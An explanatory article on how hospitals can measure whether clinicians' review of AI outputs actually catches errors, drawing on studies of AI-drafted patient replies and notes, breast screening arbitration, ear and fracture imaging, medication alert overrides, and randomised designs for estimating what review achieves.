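Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated editing without asking anyone to edit. The Dartmouth team collected clinicians' replies to patient messages and had AI models draft replies to the same messages. Another model then looked for matching content, sentence by sentence. *Precision* is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and the rest counts as text to delete. *Recall* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and the rest counts as text to add. The overall score combines them:

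F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what clinicians' replies usually contain, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.26. The researchers interpret the F1 as a 26% reduction in editing compared with writing the reply from scratch.

They also tested how well one clinician's reply would serve as another clinician's draft. For 40 messages with three expert replies each, the F1 was 0.24. By this measure, a colleague's reply is no better a draft than the AI's. Presumably most of those colleagues had written acceptable replies, so a low score alone doesn't show that a draft is bad.

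Some of the mismatch was clinically important, though. Without special prompting, 2% of the smaller models' drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

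Seegmiller and colleagues designed their score to estimate workload, and edit distance is better suited to measuring workload than safety. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. He thinks editing 75% may take more effort than starting from scratch.

The estimate assumes that a clinician would keep editing until the draft matched what they would have written unaided. An older experiment, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), suggests that clinicians stop much sooner. According to Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital system whose researchers published it, six radiation oncologists answered questions about 100 invented cancer cases, then edited GPT-4's draft replies. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's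 drafts than to the replies physicians had written themselves.

The physicians often kept GPT-4's educational material, perhaps because they found it useful. They considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send unedited. But 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk if sent as written, and 0.6% could have put the patient at risk of death, usually because GPT-4 had failed to tell the patient to seek urgent care. The similarity between drafts and edited replies shows that the starting text influences what a clinician signs, so a small edit distance is weak evidence that the clinician would have reached the same answer independently. The similarity does not establish whether the edited replies still had these dangerous gaps.

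Newer models' drafts seem to need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the record-software company Epic averaged 2.38, while drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The clinicians only estimated the effort, and the researchers did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

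### Corrections of fact and changes of style

A count of edits is more informative if researchers also record what each edit changed. In their content analysis of 200 AI-drafted notes, Guo and colleagues grouped the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences and gave each unit at least one label, often several.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edit units |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
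| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language and style | 7.2% |

Most of the editing therefore involved clinical content, but such edits are not necessarily corrections. Changing "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a dose of an epilepsy drug taken twice a day, probably fixes a transcription mistake. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail to a statement that may already have been true. The researchers did not check the drafts or the edits for accuracy, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited.

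The style category also covers only tone and expressions of certainty. No label covered reorganising or shortening a note, which clinicians frequently did. Some changes in certainty also alter a note's clinical meaning. Replacing "due to" with "likely due to" counts as style, but the next physician can learn from it that a diagnosis is still open. The eight coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

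The same research group then interviewed 30 clinicians who used an AI scribe in outpatient care, asking why they edited its drafts (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Only 17 mentioned correcting the record, for example when the AI had assigned a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Twenty-five mentioned adding the precision their specialty expects, 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence, and 26 wanted a more professional or readable note.

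These figures are counts of clinicians, not edits, so they don't measure what share of editing corrects errors. The interviewers also showed participants sample edits of several kinds, which may have prompted some of the answers. Still, much of the editing evidently has purposes other than correcting the AI's mistakes. A neurosurgeon described making sure that the note recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. Such an edit can matter a great deal to the patient even when nothing in the draft was false.

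Some clinicians also reduce their editing by changing how they talk during the visit. When a patient points to a rash, one physician says aloud that it is on the right arm so the scribe will record it. Others summarise the plan for each problem before the patient leaves. The draft then needs fewer edits because the clinician has already supplied information it would otherwise have lacked. Edit distance does not measure this contribution, so the improvement appears to come from the AI.

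### What an unedited draft can mean

A clinician may leave a draft unedited because they read it and judged it sound, because they read it and missed an error, or because they never read it. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 100 of every 1,000 drafts, and three physicians each review 1,000 drafts.

| How the physician reviews | Drafts edited | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and changes only errors | 100 | 100 |
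| Signs everything unread | 0 | 0 |
| Rewords half the drafts without checking facts | 500 | 0 |

The physician who rewords half the drafts looks the most diligent but corrects no errors. The physician who reads carefully leaves 90% of the drafts unchanged, so a target for the amount of editing would penalise the only one of the three whose review is useful. Both kinds of failure occurred in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, where some physicians sent faulty replies unedited and others edited them but left the error in.

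Trends in editing are just as ambiguous. Researchers in Davis suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes for early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. But editing should also fall when a hospital switches to a better model, even if every physician reads as carefully as before.

Time on screen can separate some of these cases. Record software can log when a clinician opened a draft, how long it stayed in view and when they signed it. The Melbourne researchers assumed a reading speed of 238 words a minute, at which their median draft of 168 words would take 42 seconds to read. A physician who signs such a draft five seconds after opening it has almost certainly not read it all. One who signs after a minute may have read it or may have been doing something else, so logs are better at ruling out a full reading than at confirming one.

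Reading time has to be measured directly to be useful here. The Melbourne study calculated 3.1 hours for reading all 248 drafts by assuming that physicians read every word. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reported a median "physician review time" of 23 hours and 25 minutes. This included all the time between the physician getting the transcription back and signing it, so presumably nearly all of it was waiting. The longest wait was 146 days, during which other staff could already see the unsigned note.

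Viewing logs can also show whether the clinician opened other records, such as the medication list before approving a dose or the source notes before approving a summary. After the New York study, the researchers worked with Epic to link the facts in each AI summary to the source notes, which would let a hospital count how often physicians open the links. A low count would not prove carelessness, because a physician who has just seen the patient may remember the facts. A hospital could test the value of its logs by checking whether physicians who catch planted errors spend longer on the draft, or open more sources, than those who miss them.

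### Scoring the draft and the signed version

To find out whether editing improved a text, researchers have to count the errors in both versions. Assessors compare each version with the same reference standard, such as a recording of the visit and the patient's chart, preferably without knowing which version is the draft. Suppose they score 300 notes and find serious errors in 45 of the drafts:

| Draft | Correct when signed | Wrong when signed |
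|---|---|---|
| Wrong (45) | 30 | 15 |
| Correct (255) | 249 | 6 |

The correction rate is 30/45, or 67%, and the harmful-change rate is 6/255, or about 2%. The number of notes with a serious error falls from 45 to 21, an improvement of 8 percentage points. Reporting only those two totals would show the net improvement but hide the six notes that the clinicians made worse.

Zhou and colleagues applied this before-and-after approach to 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Speech recognition software produced a first draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. A pharmacy or medical student transcribed each recording, replaying it at different speeds, to create the reference standard. Two annotators marked the errors in all three versions. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant,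 meaning they could plausibly affect the patient's care, directly or through problems such as billing errors.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

*For the record* attributes the fall in the share of notes with a clinically significant error, from 63.6% to 7.8%, to human review. The number of such notes fell by 121, with transcriptionists accounting for 106 and the signing physicians for 15. Hospitals that give physicians an AI draft without a transcriptionist reviewing it first cannot assume that sign-off alone would achieve the same reduction.

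The physicians' review still had value. It roughly halved the clinically significant errors that the transcriptionists had left, from 41 to 21, and reduced errors of all kinds by 29%. Physicians were apparently better at correcting significant errors than minor ones, or more willing to do so. Both figures are net of any errors the physicians introduced.

In the same notes, the amount of editing was a poor measure of correction. Physicians made stylistic changes to 71 notes, added information to 59 and deleted information from 37, but the number of notes with a clinically significant error fell by only 15.

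Some of the errors that physicians missed were obvious. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". In one order for the opioid oxycodone, the software dropped the instruction to take it only when needed, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

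The error counts are probably too low, because each annotator missed about 22% of the errors that the other found. The reference standard was also limited, because an audio recording can reveal that the software misheard a word but not whether the physician misspoke or whether the information the physician added later was true.

The physicians in this study were also checking their own dictated words. An AI scribe selects what to include from a conversation and can add statements that nobody made, so physicians may correct its errors at a very different rate. Measuring that rate requires scoring many notes. In the Davis pilot, physicians found an error that could cause serious harm in 19 of the 356 drafts they assessed, or 5.3%. At that frequency, a hospital would have to score about 1,900 drafts to find 100 with such an error.

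A hospital could use edit distance to sort its notes into unedited, lightly edited and heavily edited groups, then have assessors score the draft and final versions of a random sample from each. Errors in the unedited notes would be ones that the physician missed or never looked for. Comparing the two versions of the edited notes would show how often the physician corrected an error, introduced one, or changed the wording around one without fixing it.

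## When clinicians overrule the AI, are they right?

A risk alert or an image reading, unlike a visit note, usually gives a yes-or-no answer, and later events may show whether it was correct. This allows hospitals to use override-outcome linkage, in which they log the AI's output, the clinician's decision and the later outcome for each case, then check how often the clinician was right to overrule the AI.

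The software has to save the output before the clinician responds, along with the model version and the threshold for raising an alert, because a later version might classify the same patient differently. The hospital also has to decide in advance what counts as the outcome and how long to wait for it, such as a diagnosis of cancer within three years of a scan. Every case then belongs in one of four cells:

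| Clinician's decision | AI output was right | AI output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | Correct result kept | Error missed |
| Rejected it | Harmful change | Error corrected |

The column of wrong outputs gives the correction rate, *c*, and the column of right outputs gives the harmful-change rate, *h*.

An override rate is the share of AI outputs that clinicians overrule, and it doesn't show how often they are right to do so. Suppose the clinicians at two hospitals each override 100 of 1,000 outputs, a rate of 10%. At one hospital 90 of the overrides are right, so review raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. At the other only 10 are right, so review lowers accuracy by 8 points.

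Some researchers still treat a falling override rate as a success. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* describes a system for scoring how much confidence an AI's diagnoses deserve, and reports that the system cut the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. Clinicians rejected only 1.7% of the diagnoses with confidence scores of 90% to 99%. They may have stopped rejecting good diagnoses, stopped correcting bad ones, or both, and we can't tell which from the override rate alone.

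*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in tumour boards (meetings where specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment), warns against treating agreement between the board and the AI as a measure of correctness. In several of the studies it covers, the AI's recommendations followed the guidelines, but boards overruled them because of the patient's other illnesses, earlier side effects or wishes, which the AI had no information about.

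### How the AI's accuracy affects the score

The share of overrides that are right depends on the AI as well as the clinician. For yes-or-no outputs,

share of overrides that are right = *e·c* / (*e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*h*)

where *e* is the AI's error rate. The reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs, would have these results per 1,000 outputs:

| AI error rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Share right |
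|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 21 | 85% |
| 10% | 40 | 27 | 60% |
| 7% | 28 | 28 | 50% |
| 3% | 12 | 29 | 29% |

The same clinician's overrides will be right less often when the AI is better, so the share of correct overrides doesn't measure the clinician's judgment alone. It is still useful for telling whether review helps, because review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. If missed disease and false alarms are not equally bad, the threshold is no longer 50%.

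A hospital can judge a clinician's skill by comparing their overrides with random ones, which would be right as often as the AI is wrong. If the AI errs in 3% of cases and 29% of the clinician's overrides are right, the clinician is much better than chance at spotting its errors, even though those overrides do more harm than good.

### Arbitration in NHS breast screening

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) linked overrides to outcomes on a large scale. The NHS programme also has two people read each mammogram. In some cases, a pair of readers then decides together whether to finally recall the woman, a step called arbitration. One of the two London centres in the study arbitrates only when the first two readers disagree, and the other arbitrates every proposed recall.

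The researchers selected past mammograms from 50,000 women and analysed 45,602, excluding mainly those the AI could not process. In the AI arm, a Google system replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases with access to the AI's marks, the first reader's opinion and any earlier mammograms. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care, and the researchers already knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The researchers could therefore score every decision, whereas a hospital logging live overrides often cannot tell what would have happened under the other decision.

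| Measure in the AI arm | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers originally found at that screening | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The overall sensitivity is low because 371 of the 723 cancers were found only after the screening. Arbitration avoided roughly 3,860 false recalls among the 44,879 women without cancer, but lost about 117 true recalls among the women with cancer. It therefore avoided about 33 false recalls for each true recall lost.

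"Before arbitration" counts a woman as recalled if either the AI or the first human reader would have recalled her. Some of the false recalls therefore came from the human, so these figures do not compare review with AI alone.

The paper's other results allow an approximate comparison with AI alone. The AI marked at least one suspicious area in 94.3% of the women whose cancers screening had found and in 28.3% of those whose cancers appeared later. It also recalled 3,124 women without cancer. Combining these figures with the final decisions gives the following table, in which several entries are estimates from rounded percentages:

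| AI output | Final decision | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Recall | 344 | 817 |
| Recall | No recall | 93 | 2,307 |
| No recall | Recall | 12 | 620 |
| No recall | No recall | 274 | 41,135 |

The human readers overruled the AI in about 3,030 cases and were right in about 76% of them. They corrected 68% of its errors and wrongly changed less than 2% of its correct outputs, which raised accuracy from about 92.5% to 96%. As in the Strasbourg study, the gain came from dismissing false alarms. However, sensitivity fell from about 60% for the AI alone to 49% with human review.

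The 76% combines two kinds of override. The readers were right 96% of the time when they overruled a recall, and about 2% of the time when they recalled a woman the AI had cleared. Both figures have to be compared with a baseline, because cancer is rare and about 88% of the AI's recalls were false. Overruling recalls at random would have been right about 88% of the time. The readers did better than that, since about 30% of the women whose recall they upheld had cancer, compared with 4% of those whose recall they overruled.

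### The 93 cancers that readers overruled

Warren and colleagues examined the 93 women with cancer whom the AI had recalled and the readers had not. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 turned up at the next one. The readers avoided about 25 false recalls for each cancer whose recall they overruled if all 93 are counted, or about 177 if only the 13 that screening had found at the time are counted. The value of the arbitration therefore depends on how much patients would have gained from finding the other 80 cancers earlier.

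Some of the AI's 93 correct recalls were correct by luck. Expert readers had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. A recall might still have led to the cancer being found, but a reader who saw nothing wrong in the marked area was right about that area. In another 24 women the AI marked only the cancer, and in 20 it marked the cancer along with other areas. The remaining four had more than one cancer, and the AI marked one and missed another.

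The AI's false marks may have made readers doubt its true ones. It averaged 1.27 false marks per case in the 93 overruled cases, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. Most of the arbitrations readers worked through also concerned women without cancer (8,148 of 8,732 in the two arms).

Earlier mammograms may also have misled the readers. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI did not analyse these earlier images. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed some cancers because the breast looked unchanged. But the 93 cases are all mistakes, and the earlier images probably helped readers with many of the 2,307 correct overrides.

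After arbitration, the AI arm performed about as well as the arm with two human readers, which had a sensitivity of 48.0% and a specificity of 96.5%. Before arbitration, the AI arm had recalled about twice as many of the cancers that would otherwise appear between screenings, and more than twice as many of those found at the next screening. The readers' overrides removed most of that advantage. Warren and colleagues propose, as one remedy, recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident.

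### Ear specialists who rejected a good AI

Clinicians' overrides did much worse in a study of ear endoscopy. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul classified 100 images as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. They first worked unaided, then repeated the task three months later with the AI's answers displayed. The AI alone was 95% accurate.

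In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The researchers counted the AI's answer as accepted if the doctor's second diagnosis matched it and as rejected otherwise.

| Doctors | Rejected the AI's answer | Right after rejecting | Right after accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 of 76 | 42.3% | 96.0% |
| Senior residents | 30 of 187 | 46.7% | 96.8% |
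| Junior residents | 48 of 236 | 16.7% | 95.2% |
| All | 104 of 499 | 31.7% | 95.9% |

The doctors had some ability to spot the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in at least 32% of the answers they rejected, compared with 4% of those they accepted. But they would have had to be far more selective about which answers they rejected to improve on an AI that was right 95% of the time. With the AI's help they reached about 90% accuracy, which was much better than they did unaided but 5 points below the AI alone.

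The 31.7% also leaves out some mistaken overrides. In 33 other readings, the doctor's first diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, but the second, made with the AI's answer on screen, was wrong. Yi and colleagues attribute these to ordinary variation between readings three months apart. A hospital log would still record each one as an override, because the doctor's entry differed from the AI's.

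The study probably favoured the AI. The researchers kept only images on which two ear specialists agreed, which may have removed the difficult cases where a doctor's judgment is most useful. The test images also came from the hospital that supplied the training images.

### Radiologists who disagreed with a weaker AI

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial tool on 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile and can make them look unusual on X-rays. The tool had no special training for these patients. Seven radiologists with paediatric experience read 336 images without AI, then read them again with it at least eight weeks later.

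At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them (88%). The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and reported a false one in the other 24. The radiologists had made their readings before seeing the AI's output, so these were not overrides. Requiring five of seven to agree filters out individual mistakes, so a single radiologist's disagreements would probably be right less often.

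The second round more closely resembles sign-off. The AI alone got 276 of the 336 images right and 60 wrong. With its help, the radiologists got an average of 308 right, so they corrected about 32 more outputs than they made wrong. Even if they corrected all 60 errors, they made only 28 correct outputs wrong. At least 68% of their changes were therefore right, and the share would be higher if they corrected fewer errors.

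In some of these departures, the radiologist moved away from the AI's answer on the second reading. This happened an average of 12.7 times per radiologist, and only 47% of the changes were right. In the rest, the radiologist kept a first opinion that the AI contradicted, and these decisions must have been right more often. Radiologists changed their reading to agree with the AI about 37 times each, and 83% of those changes were right.

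The AIs' accuracy helps explain why overrides succeeded here and failed in Seoul. The ear AI was 95% accurate, while the fracture AI was right about 82% of images. Unaided, the radiologists were also more accurate than the ear doctors, at 84.6% compared with 54% to 79%. The radiologists and the fracture AI also made different mistakes, as the radiologists tended to report fractures that were not there while the AI tended to miss real ones. Together they were right about 91.6% of images, better than either alone.

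Many reader studies report only how often clinicians changed their minds. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), radiologists using an AI changed 128 of 500 diagnoses based on brain scan reports, and 104 of the changes were right. Those counts leave out the cases in which a radiologist overrode the AI by keeping a first answer that contradicted it.

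### What medication alerts have taught

Hospitals have studied overrides for much longer in prescribing software, which uses fixed rules to warn that a drug may conflict with an allergy, another medicine or poor kidney function. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers in those studies judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

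The type of alert accounts for some of that range. Reviewers approved 63.4% to 100% of overrides for drug allergy warnings, 27% to 87.5% for kidney warnings, and 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. The last range is so wide that hospitals evidently differ a great deal in which interactions trigger a warning, how physicians respond, or what reviewers consider acceptable. A high override rate can mean that most of the warnings are useless.

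Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether patients came to harm. In one of them, set in intensive care, Poly and colleagues report 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap varied by type of alert:

| Alert | Adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
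| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Drug allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Older patients | 11.1 | 0 |

The reviewers' judgments therefore predicted harm, though much less clearly for dose alerts. But these figures cover only overrides, so they do not show how often patients were harmed when the physician followed the alert, perhaps by withholding a drug the patient needed. Determining whether physicians' freedom to override made patients safer requires both rows of the accept-or-reject table.

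Harm can also be too rare to be a useful measure of override quality. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier intensive-care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Most of the overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified seven adverse events. Those events were more likely after inappropriate overrides, but seven are too few for comparing departments or physicians.

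### A good reason is not always followed by action

Prescribing software often asks physicians to choose a reason for overriding an alert, and one of the most common is that they will monitor the patient. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by 62 primary care clinicians in Massachusetts and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. In 121 of those 338, the clinician gave the reason that they would "monitor as recommended", but the records showed the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%).

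Clinicians were better at adjusting the dose, doing so in 21 of the 35 appropriate overrides where they had said they would. Overall, they carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, so only 43% of the original 496 overrides were both appropriate and followed by the intended action.

Slight and colleagues chose the clinicians with the highest override rates, so the sample was not typical. Still, the gap between what clinicians say they will do and what they actually do matters for any log of AI overrides. A physician who dismisses a deterioration alert with the comment "will reassess in an hour" has made a reasonable decision only if somebody reassesses the patient. A hospital should therefore log what happened next as well as the stated reason.

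### Judging an override in hindsight

By reading the patient's chart, a reviewer can identify reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Suppose a physician dismisses a sepsis alert because dehydration explains the patient's fast pulse, and two days later the patient develops sepsis from a new infection. Judged only by the outcome, the override was wrong. A reviewer could recognise that it was sensible at the time, but knowing about the sepsis may make the warning signs seem more obvious than they were.

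This hindsight bias can also create a false link between inappropriate overrides and harm. If reviewers call an override inappropriate partly because the patient came to harm, then harm will by definition be more common after inappropriate overrides. To prevent this, researchers can write the criteria in advance and have different people judge the decision and the outcome, with neither group knowing the other's verdict. In the intensive-care study that reported 16.5 and 2.74 events per 100 overrides, the reviewers who judged harm did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate.

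Knowing about the clinician can bias reviewers as well. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* sampled 300 alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, 200 of them from clinicians who overrode alerts frequently. The reviewers knew they might be assessing frequent overriders, but not how often any individual clinician overrode alerts. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93), but two reviewers with the same suspicion would also agree. They judged only 29.4% of overrides appropriate, the lowest share in the review by Poly and colleagues.

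Charts are also incomplete. If a patient tells a physician that she has taken two drugs together for years without trouble, and the physician overrides the alert without writing this down, a reviewer may judge the override careless. Chart review can therefore miss the private information that makes a clinician's judgment valuable. Outcomes don't depend on whether the physician recorded a reason, and over thousands of cases good and bad luck tend to even out. A hospital could use outcomes to score overrides as a group and chart review to find out why particular ones went wrong.

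### Overrides of a model in use

*Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a 2025 randomised trial, shows how hard it is to collect such data from a working predictive model. The model predicted which patients had progressing cancer and might soon need a new treatment. The researchers sent 2,136 emails to 151 physicians about possible clinical trials for these patients, and asked whether the prediction was right.

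In 44 of 254 replies (17%), the physician disagreed that the patient was likely to change treatment soon. The researchers reviewed these cases and classed only one as a clear false positive. In 27, the scans showed a mixed response or slow or uncertain progression, and in three the patient was too ill to start a new treatment. Five cases had no obvious explanation.

A patient can have a growing cancer and still be too ill for treatment, so the model may have been right about the growth and the physician right about the treatment. To score such overrides, a hospital first has to decide whether the model is predicting tumour growth or a change of treatment. If it chooses a change of treatment, it could check how many of the 44 patients started a new treatment within a set period. It would also have to check the patients whose physicians agreed with the model, and find a way to include the 88%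 of emails that received no reply.

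## How can a study find out what would have happened without the review?

Suppose a model warns that a patient is developing sepsis. If the physician dismisses the alert and gives no antibiotics, the hospital sees how the patient fares untreated but never learns what treatment would have done. If the physician accepts the alert and gives antibiotics, the hospital never learns how the patient would have fared without them. This is an example of the selective labels problem. Studying more patients does not solve it, because the hospital still sees only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

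A study mainly needs to find out what would have happened without the review in cases where the physician and the AI disagree. When the physician approves a recommendation, the patient gets the treatment the AI alone would have given, so that outcome is already known. If clinicians override 10% of a tool's outputs, only the outcomes for that 10% are missing. For image readings, later events can often reveal whether the AI was right, as in the NHS study of overruled mammograms, because a cancer is there whether or not anyone recalls the woman. For treatment decisions, the study has to be designed to estimate the missing outcomes.

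### Showing the AI's advice in a random half of cases

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' design, software computes the AI's recommendation for every case. The human makes every decision but sees the recommendation in only a random half of cases. In medical terms, the researchers score each decision by what would have happened without treatment. Treating a patient counts as correct if they would have deteriorated untreated, and as a false alarm if they would have stayed well.

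The method works only if chance alone determines who sees the recommendation and every case could be assigned to either group. A coin toss meets both conditions. The recommendation must also affect the outcome only through the decision. This assumption fails if a nurse on a ward sees the alert and checks the patient more often even though the physician has dismissed it. Finally, one case must not influence another. A physician who learns from the AI's advice may do better in the cases where it is hidden, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

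An invented example with 1,000 patients in each half shows how the calculation works:

| | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 220 |
| Untreated and deteriorated | 40 | 25 |
| Untreated and stayed well | 760 | 755 |

With the AI, clinicians missed 15 fewer patients who needed treatment. False alarms are harder to count because they are mixed in with the treated patients who needed treatment. But patients were randomly assigned, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay well untreated. The AI group has five fewer of these people among its untreated patients, so it must have five more among its treated patients. The AI therefore prevented 15 missed cases and added five false alarms, a net reduction of 10 errors per 1,000 patients.

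Nobody knows how many of the treated patients needed treatment, so the error rate of each arrangement is unknown. Researchers can still estimate the difference between the two rates from the data, subject only to sampling error. This also works if a false alarm counts for less than a missed case.

The AI alone is harder to assess, because its recommendation never takes effect without a human decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore only calculate a range for the difference between AI alone and either of the other arrangements. Their data cover 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge either demanded cash bail or released the person without it. In 948 of them, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge released 162 people for whom the algorithm had recommended bail, and their later conduct showed which of the two had been right. In another 70 cases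 (7.4% of the 948), the judge demanded bail although the algorithm had recommended release, and nobody can tell which was right.

If the 70 cases don't cancel out, they can shift the algorithm's error rate relative to the judge's by up to 7.4 percentage points, upward if the judge was right in all of them and downward if the judge was wrong in all of them. The range is therefore at most about 15 points wide, and the researchers narrow it by using both halves of the trial and the details of each case. The range is also narrower when the human and the algorithm agree more often.

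Even with this uncertainty, they found that the algorithm alone would have set unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's when the outcome was new violent crime. Only 5% of the arrests were followed by such a crime, so most of the algorithm's bail recommendations were presumably unnecessary by that measure. Seeing the recommendations made the judge agree with them about 6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The researchers used interim data and present these results as an illustration of the method.

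The scoring considers only what would happen without treatment, a limitation that matters more in medicine. It counts treating a patient who would die with or without antibiotics as a correct decision. Accounting for whether the treatment would help requires stronger assumptions.

### From the value of advice to the value of review

This design shows exactly whether the AI helps the clinician, but gives only a range for whether the clinician improves on the AI. Suppose clinicians see a model's recommendations for 1,000 patients. In 80 cases the AI recommends treatment but the clinicians decline to treat, and 65 of those patients stay well while 15 deteriorate. In another 60 cases the AI recommends against treatment but the clinicians treat anyway.

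In the first group, review added 50 correct decisions. In the second, it could add 60 more if all the patients needed treatment, or remove 60 if none did. Review therefore changes accuracy by between −1 and +11 percentage points. That range would rule out the possibility that clinicians seriously reduce the AI's accuracy, but it would not establish that they help.

A study can remove the problem by adding a group of patients for whom the AI's decision takes effect without review. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their framework allows this third group. With it, the subtraction in the table gives the exact difference between AI alone and AI plus clinician. Such a trial can also compare deaths, complications or repeat visits directly, without classifying any decision as right or wrong. This would capture benefits that scoring decisions leaves out, such as a physician who opens the chart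 to check a sepsis alert and may notice a dangerous drug interaction.

When a randomised trial is not allowed, comparing clinicians can sometimes replace it. Several studies of courts have used the fact that cases are assigned to strict and lenient decision-makers more or less at random. A hospital rota might similarly assign patients to two physicians, one who overrides 5% of a tool's alerts and one who overrides 15%. A difference in their patients' outcomes would suggest what the extra overrides achieved. The comparison fails if one physician is also better at treating patients whom both recognise as ill.

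The range can also help a hospital decide where to stop reviewing. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive a cautious rule that lets the algorithm decide alone only where it would do better than the human even at the unfavourable end of the range. Their baseline is a human deciding without AI, but a hospital could apply the same caution with a clinician who reviews AI outputs as the baseline.

### Withholding review at random

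The most direct study randomly assigns cases to review or no review. A hospital first defines a class of low-risk outputs, such as draft replies to questions about appointments, and excludes any message that mentions a worrying symptom. The software saves each draft before randomising it. Half the drafts go to a clinician, who reviews them under ordinary working conditions, and the other half go straight to the patient. Assessors who do not know which drafts were reviewed then score the results against a reference standard.

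The number of cases depends on how often the reviewer changes an output's correctness. In the earlier example with a 10% AI error rate, the reviewer corrects 4.0% of all outputs and spoils 2.7%, for a net gain of 1.3 percentage points. If assessors score both the saved draft and the signed version of each reviewed case, the number of cases needed is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × (*a* + *b*)/(*a* − *b*)²

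where *a* is the share corrected and *b* the share spoiled. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. With these figures, *n* is 7.85 × 0.067/0.013², or about 3,100 paired cases.

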